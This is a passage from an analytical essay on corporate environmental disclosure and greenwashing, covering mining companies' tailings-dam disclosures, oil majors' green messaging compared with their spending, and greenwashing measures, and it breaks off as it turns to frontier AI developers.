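All 23 of the ICMM's listed members answered the 2019 request in full. Non-members did so less often. The full-disclosure rate among non-members with dams was 29% (91 of 313) if every company that didn't reply had dams, and 70% (91 of 130) if none did.

Size probably explains much of the difference, because ICMM members tend to be very large. If all 23 members were among the 50 largest mining companies, then 21 of the other 27 responded, or 78%. If some members were outside the top 50, the rate for large non-members would be higher. Large non-members were therefore nearly as likely to respond as members, and much more likely than small companies. Only six large non-members did not respond, and some of the responses were not full disclosures.

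A second comparison uses commitments to the tailings standard. The figures below come from the Church of England's *Over half the mining sector by market capitalisation now committed to using global standard* (2024), and the averages are calculated from them.

| Position in January 2024 | Companies | Average market value |
|---|---|---|
| ICMM members, all committed | 24 | $28 billion |
| Non-members that had committed | 53 | $4.6 billion |
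| Non-members with no formal response, or using some other standard | 126 | $5.0 billion |

Another 41 non-members were considering the standard, applying a Canadian one or about to reply. Only 53 of the 220 non-members (24%) had therefore committed, compared with every member. A commitment is a promise rather than a disclosure, but the gap is in the same direction.

The 126 companies, which the Church of England called "smaller", were much smaller than the members but, on average, no smaller than the non-members that had committed. Something other than size must therefore separate the 126 from those non-members.

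Ownership is one possible explanation. In 2022 the companies that had not yet confirmed that they would implement the standard included Southern Copper, which is majority-owned by Grupo México, and the Saudi Arabian Mining Company, which the Saudi state controls. Outside shareholders can't easily remove the chair of such a company. These are only two cases, though, and the typical company in the last row may still have been small, because a few very large companies can raise an average.

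### Finance, neighbours or the industry's name

Mining companies might have disclosed to keep their access to finance, to keep the consent of people living near their mines, or to protect the industry's reputation. The investors' request is direct evidence that finance mattered. Companies were answering questions from their shareholders, and in 2019 investors with $12.5 trillion said they could review their stakes in companies that failed to disclose, according to *Non-disclosure of dam safety risks could prompt big investors to pull out*. Banks and insurers later joined the investors at a summit to review the answers.

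Investors then moved from demanding disclosure to demanding changes in conduct. The Church of England Pensions Board announced in *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* (2022) that it would vote against the chairs of companies that had not confirmed they would implement the standard. The Pensions Board managed only about £3.5 billion, so the threat's effect depended on larger investors doing the same.

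Adam Matthews, who chaired the investor group, said in 2024 that companies refusing to commit were "clearly labelling themselves as an increased risk in investors' portfolios". Voluntary disclosure theory rests on the same reasoning, which shows that demanded disclosure can work like voluntary disclosure once most large companies have complied.

It is less clear whether failing to answer cost companies money. Researchers could compare the loan rates, insurance premiums and shareholders of companies that answered with those of similar companies that didn't. They could also look at private and state-owned mining companies, which the investors did not ask. If those companies published just as much about their dams, shareholder pressure would not be the main reason for disclosure.

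Mining companies often describe their neighbours' consent as a "social licence" to operate, and Rio Tinto's technical chief said that managing tailings responsibly was fundamental to keeping it. A company that disclosed mainly to keep that licence would start with what the neighbours need to know, such as where a flood of tailings would go and how they would be warned. Some companies do this, and Cartwright and colleagues describe a flood drill at the Centinela copper mine in Chile that involved more than 400 residents. But at almost a fifth of the active facilities, companies had never formally considered the downstream effects of a failure, which suggests that neighbours had not been the main audience for disclosure.

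Conformance with the standard was highest in South America, at 83%, and lowest in Europe, at 47%, according to Mining Indaba's *Safer smarter stronger ICMM progress report highlights tailings management success*. Pressure from communities and governments after the Brazilian disasters might explain the gap, but so might differences in regulation or in the age of the dams. A better test would compare a company's mines that face local opposition or a permit renewal with its mines that don't.

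The ICMM's rules suggest that the industry's reputation matters too. When a company applies to join, a panel considers whether its failure to meet the requirements would create reputational risks for the council or its members, according to a description reposted in Mining Life Online's *International Council on Mining & Metals (ICMM)*. Vale was a member at the time of the Brumadinho disaster, so admitting only respectable companies was not enough to protect that reputation.

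But an older profile, 3BL Media's *International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM)*, describes the council's mission as both distinguishing its members as industry leaders and raising standards across the whole industry. A company that wants to stand out from other miners benefits when they look worse, even though protecting the reputation they share requires them to improve.

The 2019 letters were a kind of spillover, because one company's disaster led investors to question hundreds of others. Companies with safe dams had to answer the same questions as companies with dangerous ones. This makes it hard to tell whether companies disclosed to secure finance or to protect the industry's reputation, since lenders and shareholders may be the outsiders whose opinion of the industry matters most. Researchers could compare how far each company's shares fell after Brumadinho with whether it disclosed.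 If companies without risky dams also lost value, and those that lost most then pressed other miners to disclose, that would suggest shared reputation was the reason. If disclosure instead depended on how much new capital a company needed, finance would be the better explanation.

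## Oil companies: green advertising compared with investment

In 2019 mining companies were answering questions written by investors, but an oil company chooses its own subjects in its advertising and on social media. The amount it publishes therefore matters less than how green its claims are and whether they match its conduct. Researchers usually check the claims against *capital expenditure*, the money spent on long-lived assets such as wells, refineries and wind farms, because a company moving into cleaner energy has to build or buy the assets that produce it.

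### Four oil majors from 2009 to 2020

*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compares what two American and two European companies said, promised and spent over twelve years.

The study measured what the companies said by counting how often 39 terms, such as "climate", "renewable" and "net zero", appeared in their annual reports, then dividing by the length of each report. The terms also include "flaring" and "carbon tax", so a high count doesn't necessarily reflect well on a company.

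Each company received yearly scores on 25 questions about its promises and actions. A company scored +1 on a question if its reports showed a pledge or action in the right direction, −1 if they showed the opposite, and 0 if they showed neither. For example, a company that announced plans to produce more oil scored −1 on the question about pledging to cut production.

Fourteen questions concerned pledges and disclosure, and eleven concerned "concrete actions". Of those eleven, five were about whether the company had drawn up a strategy, and others were about whether it had joined an industry climate group or published its clean-energy spending. Only three were about lower production, less exploration, or actual spending on clean energy. Even on this lenient test, ExxonMobil and Chevron did not score above zero for actions in any year. BP and Shell did better, but most of their points came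 from pledges.

The European companies' reports came to use far more language about clean energy. Terms about the energy transition appeared 50 times in BP's report for 2009 and 418 times in its report for 2020. Shell's use of "renewable" rose from 3 mentions to 91. Chevron used the word "climate" only 45 times in all twelve years, compared with 171 times by BP in 2020 alone. ExxonMobil's figures are hard to interpret because it published short summaries in every year except 2020, and a few green phrases make up a larger share of a short document.

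The four companies' spending did not match their green advertising. From 2010 to September 2018, low-carbon energy made up more than 2% of capital expenditure at BP, 1.33% at Shell and less than 0.25% at each of the two American companies. BP had the most renewable power capacity of the four, about as much as two large gas-fired power plants.

The companies that talked more about clean energy also spent more on it, as voluntary disclosure theory would predict, but they spent very little compared with how much they talked about it. Nor did spending rise and fall with talk over time. BP reported spending $1.6 billion on alternative energy in 2011 and $750 million in 2020, when its reports discussed the energy transition at length. ExxonMobil's oil and gas output fell most steadily, which Li and colleagues attribute to market conditions rather than climate policy.

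The comparison is weaker because the spending shares stop in September 2018, while much of the green language and most of the serious pledges came later. Shell's published figures for 2020 imply that clean energy took about 5% of its capital spending that year, nearly four times its earlier share of 1.33%. The 2020 share is still small, and Shell had cut its total spending in that pandemic year, but it would be unfair to judge the company's later claims by the earlier figure.

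### Five companies' messages in 2021

*Big Oil's Real Agenda on Climate Change 2022* (2022), a report by the think tank InfluenceMap, makes a more direct comparison. InfluenceMap collected 3,421 press releases, speeches, web articles and social media posts that five companies published in 2021. It marked each one for green claims and for claims promoting oil and gas, then compared the results with each company's forecast capital spending for 2022.

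Green claims appeared in 60% of the items, and claims for oil and gas appeared in 23%. The five companies planned to put 12% of their capital spending into low-carbon activities.

| Company | Items with any green claim | Items with a claim about changing the energy mix | Items promoting oil and gas | Low-carbon share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 70% | 51% | 8% | 10% |
| ExxonMobil | 65% | 20% | 32% | 8% |
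| TotalEnergies | 62% | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| BP | 61% | 47% | 17% | 17% |
| Chevron | 49% | 31% | 37% | 5% |

ExxonMobil's figure in the first column is almost as high as Shell's, but most of its green messages were about reducing emissions, including by capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. It presented itself as a cleaner oil company, whereas the three European companies presented themselves as energy companies that also sold oil.

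The type of green claim matters when comparing advertising with spending. A company that says it is moving into wind power ought to be investing in it, whereas one that says it has fixed leaking pipes may have done so cheaply. Across the five companies, low-carbon spending has a correlation of only about 0.25 with green claims of any kind, but about 0.70 with claims about changing the energy mix. With five companies, either figure could be chance. It is still fairer to compare spending with claims about the energy mix, which appeared in 44% of all items, and a wide gap remains between advertising and investment.

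The 60% is the share of messages that contained at least one green claim, so the green share of everything the companies wrote must be lower. For example, InfluenceMap counted a TotalEnergies article about a data-science competition as green because it mentioned the company's commitment to renewable energy in passing, though it scored the article only 0.2 out of 1 for climate relevance.

The spending figures have the opposite problem, because the companies decide what to call low-carbon. TotalEnergies' 25% includes gas-fired power stations, and Shell's 10% includes gas trading. Shell also published a broader figure of about a third for "low- and zero-carbon products and services", which included chemicals and lubricants, but InfluenceMap reasonably rejected it. A stricter definition of low-carbon would have further widened the gap between advertising and investment.

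InfluenceMap also estimated that the five companies spent about $750 million a year on climate-related messages. It multiplied the number of communications staff listed on LinkedIn by a typical salary plus overheads, and assigned 62% of the total to climate. ExxonMobil's staff numbers were missing, so it used the average of the other four companies. The estimate is rough, and because it includes messages in favour of oil as well as green ones, it doesn't measure spending on greenwashing alone. It also leaves out spending on advertising agencies.

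### Oil companies, carmakers and airlines on social media

*Three Shades of Green(washing)* (Supran, Hickey and colleagues, 2022), a pilot study commissioned by Greenpeace Netherlands, extends the comparison to two other industries. It covers 2,325 posts that 22 European companies and brands published in English in June and July 2022. The researchers coded both pictures and words, and sorted posts by whether they presented the company as green or innovative, showed its ordinary business, or dealt with unrelated subjects such as sport and fashion. A post could fall into more than one group.

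| Industry | Posts | Green or innovative | Ordinary business | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel producers | 168 | 72% | 24% | 38% of capital spending was low-carbon |
| Carmakers | 1,784 | 60% | 16% | 5% of EU sales were electric |
| Airlines | 373 | 60% | 49% | Lobbying grades from D− to C− |

The paper's headline figure, that 67% of all posts were green, can't be right, because the published counts add up to 1,389 green posts, or 60%. The mistake doesn't affect the figure for fossil fuel producers.

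The 38% for those producers is also misleading because one of the five, RWE, is a German power company that put 95% of its capital spending into low-carbon technology in the first half of 2022. Without RWE, the figure falls to 20%. Judging by the averages, RWE wrote about a quarter of the group's posts. Even if all of those were green, about 63% of the posts from Shell, TotalEnergies, Eni and Repsol must have been green too. For these four oil companies, the gap is therefore at least 63% against 20%, wider than the published 72% against 38%.

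The result for carmakers depends almost entirely on how their business is measured. Green posts made up 60% of their total, about twelve times the electric share of their sales. But a carmaker has to invest in electric models before it can sell them. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, the two that published usable figures, put about 22% of their capital spending into low-carbon work. When Supran and colleagues assumed that BMW and Stellantis had each spent a quarter of their promised €30 billion in 2022, the industry's figure rose to 52%, not far below the green share of posts.

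For airlines, the problem is that pictures of nature counted as green. Nature appeared in the pictures of 97% of their green posts, but only 15% of those posts, or about 9% of all airline posts, made a green point in words. An airline advertising flights to Greece will show clear water and blue sky whether or not it is trying to look green. The pictures may well make the airline seem greener anyway, since Supran and colleagues cite experiments in which natural scenery made people think a brand was more ecological.

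The evidence of intent is stronger for the fossil fuel producers. Images of nature appeared in 54% of their posts that made green claims in words and in 22% of those that didn't. Some of this is unavoidable, since wind turbines are usually in open countryside, but the difference is large.

Only six of the 2,325 posts mentioned climate change or global warming, even though Europe was having a record heatwave, and none of the six came from Shell. Meanwhile, Shell's annual reports used climate-related terms more and more often. The most likely explanation is that the reports and posts have different audiences. Companies must discuss climate change with shareholders, who want to know how climate policy will affect the business, but can still avoid the subject with the public.

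### What the gap between messages and money proves

These comparisons are good evidence that oil companies' messages gave a distorted picture of their business. Seven in ten items of Shell's 2021 publicity made green claims and fewer than one in ten argued for oil and gas, so a person who knew the company only through its publicity would have been badly wrong about where its money was going.

A gap between a company's green advertising and its green investment doesn't prove that any particular claim was false. A company could publish 60 accurate posts about one wind farm and 40 about other things. New projects are more newsworthy than old oil fields, and companies don't divide their publicity in proportion to their budgets. To show that a claim was false or misleading, someone has to examine the claim itself. Dutch advertising regulators did this when they found against several of Shell's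 campaigns in 2021 and 2022, including one that told motorists they could drive "CO2-neutral".

The comparisons also can't show that oil companies exaggerate more than companies in cleaner industries, because the studies covered only oil, cars and aviation, which are all high-impact. Even with a cleaner industry included, the result could depend on the measure used. Suppose a bank mentions the environment in 20% of its posts and spends 1% of its capital budget on renewable power. The corresponding figures for the five oil companies are 60% and 12%. The bank looks worse by the ratio of messages to spending, which is 20 for the bank and 5 for the oil companies, but the oil companies look worse by the difference, which is 48 percentage points for them and 19 for the bank.

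The example also suggests why control groups are rare. Capital spending is a sensible test for an oil company because the main environmental question about it is whether it will keep investing in oil. It is a poor test for a bank, whose largest effects come through its loans, or for a software company with few physical assets. Researchers who want to cover many industries need a measure that applies to all of them. Cross-industry greenwashing scores are attempts at such a measure.

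InfluenceMap judges companies against the goals of the Paris climate agreement, and Greenpeace wanted to know about polluters, so neither needed to compare them with companies in other industries, such as banks. Research into an industry effect does need that comparison, and could start with the airline pictures. If hotel chains post as many beach pictures as airlines do, the pictures aren't evidence of anything specific to aviation.

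### Separate campaigns and joint ones

A green campaign by a single oil company is weak evidence that it wants to protect the industry's reputation, since Shell, for example, may simply want to look better than Chevron. The five companies' messages in 2021 fit this competitive motive fairly well. The European companies promoted their move into other energy sources, ExxonMobil promoted lower emissions, and Chevron devoted a larger share of its effort than the others to defending oil and gas. Companies trying to protect a shared reputation would have more reason to agree on a message.

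Unlike a company's own advertising, a trade association's campaign carries no company's brand and helps all the members who pay for it, including competitors. That is direct evidence of a group motive, though the motive could be to influence legislation rather than improve the industry's reputation.

Two changes of name suggest that oil trade associations act partly out of concern for their reputation. Oil and Gas UK became Offshore Energies UK, and the American Petroleum Institute began describing its members as the "natural gas and oil" industry, with gas first. Individual companies had similarly begun to call themselves energy companies. These changes cost very little, however, and don't show how much the associations spent on promoting a greener image.

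Lobbying is better documented. InfluenceMap's *Big Oil's 'Low Carbon' Investments and Lobbying* (2022) lists BP, Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil as members of the American Petroleum Institute. InfluenceMap gave the institute an F for climate lobbying, and gave BP and Shell a C−. A company can therefore publish green messages under its own name while its association opposes climate policy on its behalf. Lobbying through an association is joint action, but it seems aimed at keeping rules weak, and it could damage the industry's reputation if the public noticed.

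BP and Shell joined the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, an industry group, in 2015, and ExxonMobil and Chevron joined in 2018. If the group improved the reputation of oil companies in general, the two American companies benefited for three years without contributing.

### Canada's law on environmental claims

The Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's largest oil sands producers, was promoting a shared plan to reach net-zero emissions from their operations when Parliament amended the Competition Act in June 2024. The amendment required businesses to be able to substantiate claims about the environmental benefits of their activities using an "internationally recognized methodology". The Alliance responded by removing almost everything from its website.

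The Alliance said it stood by the accuracy of what it had published, but that the new rules were too uncertain and the possible penalties too serious. Critics took its removal of the material as an admission that the claims could not be supported.

The removal alone does not establish either interpretation. A group that knew some of its claims were weak could have deleted only those. Taking down nearly everything looks more like legal caution or a protest meant to pressure the government. But if voluntary disclosure theory is right, a producer that could prove its emissions were falling should have welcomed the law, because it had a reason to publicize its record just when its competitors went quiet.

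Later changes make it possible to test the Alliance's explanation. Canada's Competition Bureau published final guidance on the rules in June 2025, and in November the government proposed dropping the requirement for an internationally recognized methodology but still requiring substantiation. If uncertainty was the obstacle, companies should have begun making well-supported claims again after the guidance. If they do so only once the methodology requirement is gone, the standard of proof was more likely the obstacle.

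Knowing what each member did on its own website would also help. If the members kept their own figures online and removed only the joint campaign, that would suggest the campaign contained claims that no single company wanted to defend.

### When companies cut their low-carbon plans

If green claims follow investment, a company should make fewer of them when it cuts its low-carbon plans. In February 2025, BP reduced its planned yearly spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion and raised its spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion. Five years earlier, it had pledged to spend $5 billion a year on low-carbon energy by 2030.

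The three studies of oil companies' messages can't show whether BP's claims shrank too, because their data end in 2020, 2021 and the summer of 2022. BP's earlier history gives reasons to expect either result. Its use of climate and clean-energy terms fell to a low between 2012 and 2017, but then recovered strongly without a matching recovery in spending.

The simplest way to find out would be to repeat InfluenceMap's count, looking at the type of claim as well as the number. BP might replace claims about wind farms with claims about cutting leaks from its wells, as ExxonMobil did in 2021, which would leave its overall percentage of green messages almost unchanged. It might instead drop green claims and promote oil and gas as a source of secure energy, which InfluenceMap already counts separately. The first change would suggest that BP still felt it needed to look green. The second would suggest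 that it had found another way to justify its business to the public, or no longer thought the public wanted to hear green claims.

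## Greenwashing scores: whether high-impact industries exaggerate more

Greenwashing means presenting a firm as greener than its conduct warrants. Researchers have several ways to measure it, which can be applied to banks and retailers as well as oil companies. Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, in *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, reviewed 111 studies that use such measures and found no widely accepted method. Only nine of the studies use actual incidents, and most of the measures identify firms whose claims and conduct seem not to match, which doesn't establish that anyone was misled.

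Whether high-impact industries exaggerate more can depend on how greenwashing is measured. One measure finds that firms in these industries greenwash less than other firms, while another finds that energy companies and utilities greenwash the most by a wide margin.

### Reports compared with ratings

Ruiz-Blanco, Romero and Fernandez-Feijoo (2021), in *Green, blue or black, but washing*, scored each firm on what it said and on what it did, then subtracted the second score from the first. They started with the 100 largest listed companies in the United States and collected 360 yearly reports from 2013 to 2016. About 31% of the reports came from high-impact industries, which here included drug makers and transport companies as well as the usual industries.

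To score what firms said, the researchers used software to find sentences containing terms such as "emission", "biodiversity" and "child labor". A sentence counted once if it contained only words, twice if it had a number and three times if it had a sum of money. They divided the total by the length of the report and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. To score what firms did, they put Bloomberg's environmental and social ratings on the same scale. The greenwashing score is the first score minus the second, so a firm with 0.50 for reporting and 0.30 for its rating would have a greenwashing score of 0.20.

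The average environmental greenwashing score was 0.095. Firms in high-impact industries scored 0.076 lower than other firms, a little under half a standard deviation, after controls for size, year and reporting practices such as outside assurance. The same firm can appear four times in the data, but correcting for this would at most roughly double the standard error, and the result would probably still be statistically significant.

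The rating is a bigger problem because, as with KLD's ratings, high-impact firms could score well by publishing more data without polluting less. Bloomberg starts from what a company discloses, checks 120 indicators with the company and other sources, and marks the company down for missing information.

The ratings also vary much more than the environmental reporting scores. They range from 0.02 to 0.82, while the reporting scores range from 0.33 to 0.62. The published standard deviation for reporting, 0.485, is impossible for scores in that range and is probably a misprint for 0.0485. If so, the greenwashing score has a correlation of about −0.96 with Bloomberg's rating, so a high greenwashing score means little more than a low rating.

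The main finding is that large American firms in high-impact industries had better ratings than comparable firms elsewhere. They may have been better managed, or they may have disclosed more, but neither is good evidence about exaggeration. The reporting score doesn't help much, because a firm that puts a dollar figure on its cleanup costs gets three times as much credit for "talk" as one that makes a vague promise.

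### Rising ratings and recorded damage

Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy, in *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement*, used actual incidents instead. They followed 1,218 large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed economies from 2008 to 2020. A company counted as a greenwasher in any year when two things happened together:

1. Its environmental score from the ratings provider Refinitiv went up.
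2. It was responsible for environmental damage in a database of publicly reported losses above $100,000.

Damage counted only if a court or regulator had found the company responsible, or the company had accepted responsibility. About 7% of the companies met both conditions at least once in the 13 years, and this share varied greatly by industry.

| Industry | Companies | Greenwashers at least once | Share |
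|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 47 | 19 | 40.4% |
| Utilities | 69 | 19 | 27.5% |
| Materials, including metals and chemicals | 96 | 10 | 10.4% |
| Consumer staples | 91 | 5 | 5.5% |
| Financials | 183 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Information technology | 128 | 0 | 0% |

Energy, utilities and materials had 48 greenwashers among 212 companies (23%), compared with 37 among 1,006 (less than 4%) in all other industries.

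These raw shares don't control for company size, and a large company has more sites where something can go wrong. Keresztúri and colleagues ran regressions, but these compare each company with itself in other years, so they can't estimate the effect of an industry that the company never leaves.

More seriously, the measure may mostly be counting accidents. Suppose a company's environmental score rises in half of all years, for reasons unrelated to greenwashing. If the company is responsible for damage in one year, it has a 50% chance of being counted as a greenwasher. With damage in four years, its chance of being counted at least once is 94%. Keresztúri and colleagues spread the cost of long-running misconduct over all the years it lasted, so a single leak that lasts four years can give a company four chances to be counted. An oil company and a bank could therefore get very different results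 even if they described themselves in the same way.

The measure also depends on who gets caught. It identified 55 of 480 American companies (11.5%) but only 2 of 215 Japanese ones (0.9%). Japanese companies may be more careful, but more lawsuits and stricter enforcement in the United States would produce the same gap. Keresztúri and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because companies can hide damage. How much stays hidden may vary by industry, since an oil spill is harder to conceal than damage at a retailer's supplier abroad.

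One way to check is to compare, within each industry, how often ratings rose in years with and without damage. If they rose about equally often in both, the high share in energy would reflect the number of accidents rather than a special effort to look green.

### How the two measures rank the same firms

A hypothetical oil company and retailer show how the measures can produce opposite rankings. For simplicity, both measures use the same environmental rating.

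| Invented figures | Oil company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Environmental rating last year | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Environmental rating this year | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Damage for which a court found it responsible | $2 million spill | None |
| Reporting score minus this year's rating | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Did the rating rise in a year with damage? | Yes | No |

Under Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues' method, the retailer is the greenwasher because it talks as much as the oil company but has a much lower rating. Keresztúri and colleagues would instead classify the oil company as the greenwasher, because its rating rose in the year of the spill.

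Even if the oil company had published a complete account of the spill, including its cause, volume and cost, it would still count as a greenwasher, because the second measure doesn't use the contents of its report. A company with frequent incidents can therefore be candid and still be classed as a greenwasher. The measure would also miss the retailer advertising its recycled bags while its delivery vans burned more diesel, because ordinary emissions aren't incidents.

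The two methods also treat ratings in opposite ways. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues take a high rating as evidence of good conduct, whereas Keresztúri and colleagues take a rising one as evidence of successful self-promotion. When the oil company's rating rises from 0.55 to 0.60, its greenwashing score falls under the first method, but the second classifies it as a greenwasher because of that rise. Ratings probably reflect both conduct and self-promotion, so they are poorly suited to separating the two.

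A third index, from a study of how customers respond to greenwashing, ranks industries differently again. It covers 7,365 firms in 47 countries and runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning more greenwashing. According to AmCham Greece's *do firms greenwash*, an article by one of the researchers, agriculture, forestry and fishing scored highest at 0.38. Finance scored 0.26, while mining and construction, manufacturing, and retail and wholesale trade all scored 0.23. These groups are too broad to support firm conclusions, since manufacturing includes both chemical plants and furniture makers, but the scores give no sign that heavy industry as a whole exaggerates more.

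### Whether firms publish the figures that matter

In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) use "selective disclosure" to mean publishing only harmless figures and leaving out the most damaging ones. They found less of it among companies that do more environmental damage. Their journal article, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007.

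An earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, explains the calculation. The research firm Trucost listed the environmental indicators relevant to each company, such as particular pollutants, and estimated the damage from each in dollars. The score is then

$$\text{Selective disclosure} = \frac{\text{indicators disclosed}}{\text{relevant indicators}} - \frac{\text{damage from disclosed indicators}}{\text{total damage}}$$

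In the draft's example, a railway company publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of its damage. Its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30, and the positive score means that it left out some of its worst pollutants.

The greenwashing score is a better measure for this purpose than the other two because it compares what a firm discloses with the harm the disclosure covers. However, a firm that publishes nothing scores 0, the same as a firm that publishes everything. Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without the firms that published nothing and got nearly identical results.

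Marquis and colleagues attribute the pattern to scrutiny. Campaigners and regulators watch the worst polluters most closely, so hiding something is riskier for these firms. Differences between countries support this. Damaging firms were especially unlikely to disclose selectively if they were headquartered in countries with many environmental groups, or strong civil liberties and political rights. The same was true of damaging firms in more globalised countries and those listed on foreign exchanges.

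Legal duties probably explain some of the pattern but not all of it. Countries with many environmental groups may also have stricter reporting laws, but the measure counts only worldwide figures, so a multinational could not get credit just by filing the numbers its home country requires for domestic plants.

Keresztúri and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. They used a country's recycling rate as a proxy for public concern about the environment, and found fewer greenwashers where the rate was higher, particularly in energy, utilities and materials. But their estimate is too large to be believable. It implies that the largest change in recycling within any country would cut a company's yearly chance of greenwashing by 8.4 percentage points, when only 7% of companies met the definition even once in 13 years.

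The selective-disclosure measure could unfairly favour high-impact industries. Suppose a cement maker has 20 relevant indicators and greenhouse gases cause 80% of its damage. If it publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions, its score is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75, which makes it look very frank. A firm whose damage is spread evenly over 20 indicators would score 0 for publishing any one of them, although both firms disclosed one indicator and withheld 19. Marquis and Toffel controlled for industry, which should reduce this problem, though their industry codes were broad.

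The study's measure of environmental damage comes from Trucost, which divided each company's revenue among 464 lines of business and applied pollution factors to each. As the draft describes this method, two refineries with the same sales would get about the same estimate, even if one was much cleaner. The finding is therefore mostly about firms in more damaging lines of business, not firms with bad records for their industry. This makes it more relevant to an industry effect than it first appears, but less informative about a firm's own performance.

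So environmentally damaging firms under scrutiny seem to publish a fairer selection of figures. The study doesn't test whether those figures are accurate, or whether the same firms mislead people in their advertising.

### Metal firms' websites and satellite data

Satellites provide evidence about firms' conduct that doesn't come from the firms themselves. *No Systematic Greenwashing in the US Metals Industry*, published by the German economic research institute ZEW, describes a study that compared metal firms' websites with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide. Metal processing is one of the largest sources of this gas, which contributes to acid rain and fine particles.

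The researchers used artificial intelligence to classify about 9,400 American firms by how they presented themselves. They classed 760 (8%) as sustainable and 4,821 (51%) as not sustainable, and the remaining 3,822 had no website. The firms that presented themselves as sustainable had less effect on local sulphur dioxide than the others did, so the study found no evidence of systematic greenwashing in the industry.

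The result fits voluntary disclosure theory, since the cleaner firms were the ones claiming to be clean. But it is an average, and ZEW notes that individual firms probably do greenwash. The satellite also measures the air over an area, so it can be hard to separate a firm's emissions from its neighbours'. The type of firm could matter too. A small workshop that cuts sheet metal emits almost no sulphur dioxide, so if most firms with green websites were workshops of this kind, their claims would match the satellite data even if none of them had tried to pollute less. A firm that emits very little sulphur dioxide might also be polluting in other ways, such as into a river.

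The study covers only one industry, so it can't show whether metal firms exaggerate more or less than retailers. It does show that green claims can be uncommon in a high-impact industry, since only about 14% of the firms with websites presented themselves as sustainable. By comparison, 60% of the oil majors' messages in 2021 made green claims. A few famous companies may not be typical of firms in dirty industries.

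### Whether customers punish greenwashing

A firm's incentive to exaggerate depends partly on what happens when people find out. Kassinis, Kay and colleagues studied this in 2022, using the index that ranked agriculture highest. Over 15 years, firms that greenwashed had lower sales unless they belonged to a stigmatised industry, according to *Boys will be boys*, a summary of the results from the Journal of Management Studies. These were "sinful" industries such as tobacco and gambling, and "dirty" ones such as oil, mining and chemicals. In the other industries, the loss was about 9% of sales, according to AmCham Greece.

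The researchers interpret this as leniency from customers who already expect an oil company to mislead them and so aren't disappointed when it does. Sales figures alone can't establish that interpretation.

A high score on the index doesn't mean that customers knew about the greenwashing. The researchers calculated the scores themselves, and a firm could have a wide gap between what it said and what it did without any newspaper reporting it. A struggling firm might also cut its environmental spending but keep its promises on its website, and its sales might fall because it was struggling rather than because of the greenwashing.

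The second is that customers of dirty industries often have little choice. A driver angry with one oil company can switch filling stations, but may well buy fuel from the same refinery. Mining and chemical companies sell mainly to other businesses, and their revenue depends heavily on commodity prices. Sales could therefore hold up even if every customer disapproved of the greenwashing.

The researchers tested the explanation directly in an experiment with 434 consumers (458 in another account by one of them). The Conversation's *Stigma is an awful burden for business* describes the design. Each participant read a statement in which a firm professed honesty, integrity and environmental sustainability. The statements differed only in whether the firm sold oil and gas, solar and wind power, or stationery. Participants then saw an independent audit that found the firm was either living up to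 its values or failing to.

A bad audit did much less harm to trust in the oil and gas company, and this made people more willing to buy from it. Participants also credited a greenwashing "dirty" firm with more integrity than other greenwashing firms. They seem to have judged each firm against what they expected of it. Low initial trust in the oil company would explain the smaller drop, since trust had little room to fall, but not the higher integrity rating.

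The experiment supports the leniency explanation better than the sales data do, but it used only one industry to represent all dirty ones. Solar power is also an unusually harsh comparison, because failing an environmental audit undermines a solar company's main selling point, so the comparison with stationery is fairer. Participants also said what they would buy rather than spending their own money.

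There is also some evidence against the idea that customers keep ordinary firms honest. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues expected firms in industries that deal closely with consumers to exaggerate less, but these firms scored 0.035 higher on the combined environmental and social measure. They suggested that such firms may expect to escape detection. The measure depends too much on ratings for this to be strong evidence. Still, it is a reason for caution about the proposal in The Conversation's article that governments should concentrate on greenwashing in dirty industries and leave the rest to the market, because customers can only punish exaggeration they find out about.

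### What leniency does to the incentive

Customers' leniency lowers the expected cost of a false green claim for an oil company. If a false claim raises a food company's sales by 3% and exposure would cut them by 9%, the claim pays only when the chance of exposure is below one in three. For an oil company whose customers don't punish it at all, the claim pays however likely exposure is, as long as it brings in more than the company spends on advertising it.

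But the same low expectations should make the claim less useful. Customers who assume that oil companies mislead them have little reason to believe an advertisement about wind farms. If the claim raises sales by only 0.1%, it may not be worth making, even with no penalty. Leniency could therefore lead to more exaggeration or to fewer green claims of any kind. The experiment can't show which, because every participant read the firm's green statement. A group that read no such statement would have shown how much trust the statement added.

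If customers discount everything the oil industry says, a company with a good record gains little by telling them the truth, and voluntary disclosure theory no longer applies to that audience. The participants in the experiment knew almost nothing about the oil company except its industry, and judged it by that. Its position is close to that of members of the distrusted group in Tirole's model, for whom honesty isn't worthwhile.

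According to the Journal of Management Studies, however, stigmatised firms don't escape punishment altogether, and regulators, investors and campaigners may be much less forgiving than customers. This could explain why damaging firms publish a fairer selection of figures even though customers are lenient with them, since campaigners read environmental data more closely than motorists do. If so, high-impact firms would be more careful in their reports than in their consumer advertising, and the difference would be smaller in other industries. Researchers could test this by checking the same firms' reports and advertisements, claim by claim, in both oil and retail.

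## Frontier AI developers: whether they fit the pattern

The industries that researchers have studied most cause measurable harm, such as pounds of toxic releases or barrels of spilled oil. Much of the harm that frontier AI developers warn about has not happened, and some may never happen. Researchers can therefore count what these developers publish more easily than they can check it against the developers' conduct.

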